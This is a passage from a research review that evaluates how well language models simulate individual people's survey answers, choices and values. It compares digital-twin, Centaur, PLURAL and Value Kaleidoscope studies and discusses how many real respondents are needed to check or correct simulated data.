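Simulations using demographics were about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The simulation given the most information about each person closed two-thirds of the gap between that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Much shorter interviews also worked, since removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

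A simulation could score higher than the 79.5% retest figure, so the 92% obtained by dividing 72.8 by 79.5 doesn't show how close the simulation is to the best possible score. If every question had two options and everyone slipped equally often, a retest figure of 79.5% would mean that 11.6% of answers were slips. A model that knew everyone's settled view would then match 88.4% of their answers.

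Much of the accuracy also comes from the human data. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, reached 72.6% from demographics and survey answers without a language model, but they had to learn from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The language model's main advantage is that it can attempt a question nobody has answered yet.

Simulations are less useful for population averages. The averages from the richest simulation were off by 0.16 standard deviations on a typical question, about the error expected from a random sample of 39 people. Simulating more people wouldn't reduce the model's error, because it is systematic.

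### New questions and real choices

Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey answers from other answers and life stories. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited about 2,000 Americans, who had each answered more than 500 questions for the Twin-2K-500 dataset, to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They then gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, each person's earlier answers and had it do the same studies as that person's "digital twin".

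Accuracy here is one minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations from 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for the model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The full answers did help to rank people, raising the correlation between simulated and real answers from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.20, but both correlations are low. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve results overall.

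These findings are less encouraging than those of Park and colleagues, whose model is newer and whose test questions were closer to the information it received. Both differences probably contribute to the gap, but we can't tell from these two studies how much. Peng and colleagues also found signs that familiarity with an experiment helps. Their twins reproduced a well-known experiment on default options but not a new one designed to show the same effect.

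Choices with real consequences are harder to predict than opinions. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' richest simulation, which included two hours of conversation with each person, did no better than simpler methods. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 using demographics alone and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everybody. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in psychological experiments, telling models a participant's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers hardly changed how well they predicted that person's responses.

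Self-descriptions thus help predict what else people say, but there is little evidence so far that they help predict what people do. This is a serious gap for a collector who wants to know whether the student would really give up a day's wages for her grandmother, though it may not matter to one who only wants to know what people prefer when asked.

### Training on experiments

A language model can also learn from records of what people did. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 3.1 to predict each choice in Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. The resulting model, also called Centaur, gave an average probability of 64% to the choices of people it had not trained on, compared with 56% for Llama without this training and 57% for specialised psychological models.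 These percentages are geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.

Centaur also did better than Llama on tasks missing from its training data. When a familiar task about spaceships became a story about magic carpets, Centaur assigned a probability of 60% to the choices people made, compared with 53% for Llama. When a gambling task had three options instead of two, the figures were 66% and 54%, though Psych-101 included similar tasks with more than three options. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data entirely, the figures were 19% and 15%. The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues used a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants, and again found that Centaur improved on unseen tasks, with a modest average effect size of 0.28.

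For models of human behaviour, human data is scarcer than computing power. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes training fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, each in 3 to 49 hours on a single graphics card.

For value learning, Centaur is most promising as a model of the planner. In many of its tasks the experimenter sets the goal, such as collecting points, so people's choices show how they pursue a known goal and where they go wrong. In ordinary life people's goals aren't known in advance, so even with a perfect Centaur, a data collector would still have to ask the student whether she was glad she chose the videos.

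### Answers that are too alike

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built IndieValueCatalog by turning 93,279 people's answers to 253 World Values Survey questions into short statements. A model read up to 200 of a person's statements and predicted which other statements that person would agree with.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
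|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Majority among the most similar people in a pool of 1,600 | 70.4% |
| The same, using the full pool | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, given 200 facts about a person, did slightly worse than a rule that gave everybody the same answer. Park and colleagues' results suggest that current models would do better, at least for Americans. The last three rows are still useful because they show that a simple search for similar people easily beat GPT-4o when there were enough real answers to search.

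Simulated people also tend to resemble one another more than real people do. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the simulated twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. In the updated study by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographics had 70% of the real spread, and adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. The demographic simulations also made attitudes follow political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among real people. This leaves out people with unusual combinations of views, whose choices would best show how one value trades off against another.

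The training that makes a model useful can also make it worse at simulating people. Developers first train a *base model* on text, then use *post-training* to turn it into an assistant. Binz and colleagues found that base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. In the Qwen family, the average effect size of this difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) likewise reports that current instruction tuning makes models worse at reproducing the range of answers in a population. Its proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains models on more than 40 datasets that require them to match varied answers. Anyone collecting simulated answers should therefore try a base model as well as the latest assistant.

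Another approach is to generate the variety deliberately. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a country into groups using public statistics, has a model write several viewpoints for each group, and averages the resulting predictions. With small open models, the average distance from real survey results fell from 0.32–0.42 to 0.27–0.29 on a standard measure. The remaining error is at least as large as that from predicting an even split when people divide 80–20.

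### From survey answers to training examples

Hybrid datasets keep some human data and let a model extend it. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, start from the Integrated Values Survey, which questioned representative samples in 92 countries between 2017 and 2022. They work in four steps:

1. They sort the survey questions into 59 groups and keep the 41 about what people ought to do. Questions about how the world is, or about personal habits, drop out.
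2. They select 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each person and group of questions, a language model reads the person's demographics and answers. It writes five situations in which someone asks an assistant for advice, each with a reply that fits the person's answers and one that doesn't.
4. A second prompt expands the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

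This produces about 500,000 comparisons, or 250 for each of the 2,000 people surveyed. The values come from people's survey answers, so the data inherits the survey's sampling and its gaps. The model generates the situations and infers what each value implies in them. None of the people saw the situations or chose between the replies. Generating another 250 comparisons per person would vary the wording but add no further evidence about anyone.

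The weak point is the model's inference from a person's general values to their judgment of a particular case, since questionnaire answers predicted such judgments little better than guessing in the four-country study by Yao, Hwang and colleagues. Someone who says in a survey that family is very important may still think that a nephew should repay his loan.

Agarwal and colleagues showed that generated comparisons keep much of the information in people's survey answers. Among five countries, a simple classifier could identify a person's country from the survey answers 89% of the time and from the generated comparisons 78% of the time. Training a small Llama model on one country's comparisons moved its answers 16–28% closer to that country's profile in a separate survey of managers. For India, the improvement was 18% with comparisons based on real answers and 7% with the same number based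 on invented personas. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's replies as more typical of their country 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone wasn't significant. The researchers had also picked the prompts on which the two models differed most.

### Generating values for people to check

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts from 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of an ethics model. GPT-4 then listed values, rights and duties that might matter in each situation, and marked whether each one supported or opposed the action. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. The resulting dataset has 218,000 entries.

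People then checked a tenth of them. All three annotators approved 91% of the entries, and they suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than the first, because thinking of a missing value takes much more effort than approving a listed one. A further check with 613 Americans from varied backgrounds found no notable differences between groups in which entries they agreed with.

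The situations thus come from people, but only from those who wanted to try out an ethics model. GPT-4 supplied the values, and the human checks mainly show that these values are plausible, not how much weight anyone gives them. Sorensen and colleagues trained models on the data to score how relevant a value is to a situation, but these scores correlated only 0.25–0.31 with the share of people who called the value relevant.

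The method can still help in planning a study. Researchers collecting data could generate candidate values for every situation and look for conflicts that the existing data don't cover. When the generated values conflicted, other datasets were more likely to have marked the situation as ambiguous or controversial, so the method can also suggest where to ask more people.

### What models can and can't fill in

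| Gap in the data | What a model can supply | What still has to come from people |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | Realistic situations, values that may be at stake, average verdicts on familiar cases | How much each value weighs for those facing the situation |
| Time | Views that people had written about before its training ended | Changes since then |
| People | Missing answers for someone who has already given many | Thinly documented groups and private choices |

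Most survey answers barely change from one year to the next, so a language model that predicts no change will look accurate in a test. To test whether a model can predict recent change, a data collector should take questions from a survey wave later than the model's training data, choose those whose answers changed, and score the predicted change instead of the level. Giving the model access to the news would reveal events, but not how people privately reacted to them.

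People mostly write what they are willing to have read, so private choices are missing from the text that language models learn from. If the student visits her grandmother partly because she hopes for a loan, she probably hasn't posted about it. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins did worse on socially sensitive outcomes and seemed to give the more respectable answer.

More human data is needed to improve accuracy for poorly documented groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In Park and colleagues' simulations, interviews and surveys reduced the accuracy gap between education levels from 6.9 to 2.7 points, although the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

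### How many people a check needs

A collector needs real answers from about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.16 standard deviations in an average. The collector needs that many for each question and for each group whose average matters.

Comparing the model's answers with people's on a random sample of questions can put an upper limit on how often the model fails, without collecting human answers to every question. If none of 60 randomly chosen questions shows a serious error, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the questions do. Collecting 300 answers to each of the 60 questions means 18,000 answers, which 900 people could provide by answering 20 each. A collector with only one or two questions would do better to ask people directly.

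The same answers can also correct the model. Suppose a collector simulates a very large group and questions n of its members directly. The average error among those n people then corrects the simulated average for everyone. With the best weighting, the corrected average has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-r^2)}{n}$$

where σ² is the variance of real answers and r is the correlation between real and simulated ones. At the twins' correlation of 0.20, 1,000 real answers are worth 1,042. At 0.64, the uncorrected figure Park and colleagues report for questions with ordered answers, they are worth about 1,690. Even this is somewhat optimistic, because their measure estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes instead of recorded answers. It also requires an interview with everyone in the simulated group, and Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the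 first round of surveys and experiments.

Some researchers let the model answer only when it is confident. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a digital twin, meaning a model that imitates a particular person, answered 51.1% of that person's questions and left the rest to the person. Its confident answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, which is too large an error to settle most close choices. As with active sampling, the person should also answer a random share of the questions where the model is confident.

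### Predicting values and acting on them

A model that predicts people's values well may not act on them. GPT-4.5's accuracy on the 555 scenarios shows that it could predict what people find appropriate, but the test didn't measure whether its own behaviour was appropriate.

PLURAL's comparisons clearly differed between countries, but the advice from models trained on them with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Training the models directly on the preferred replies raised this to 30%. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models could still describe the differences missing from their advice, so it isn't clear whether the models failed to learn those differences or learned them but didn't use them.

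Sometimes a developer won't want a system to act on a value it can predict. The trained models barely moved towards their target countries on gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the change. For survey respondents who said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains comparisons that defend this view. Better prediction won't settle whether an assistant should follow these comparisons, and people have to make that decision.

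The two abilities therefore need separate tests. A researcher could test prediction by asking the student's assistant whether she would take a paid shift on the day she had promised to visit her grandmother. The researcher would test action by letting the assistant manage her calendar, sending it the offer and seeing whether it accepts.
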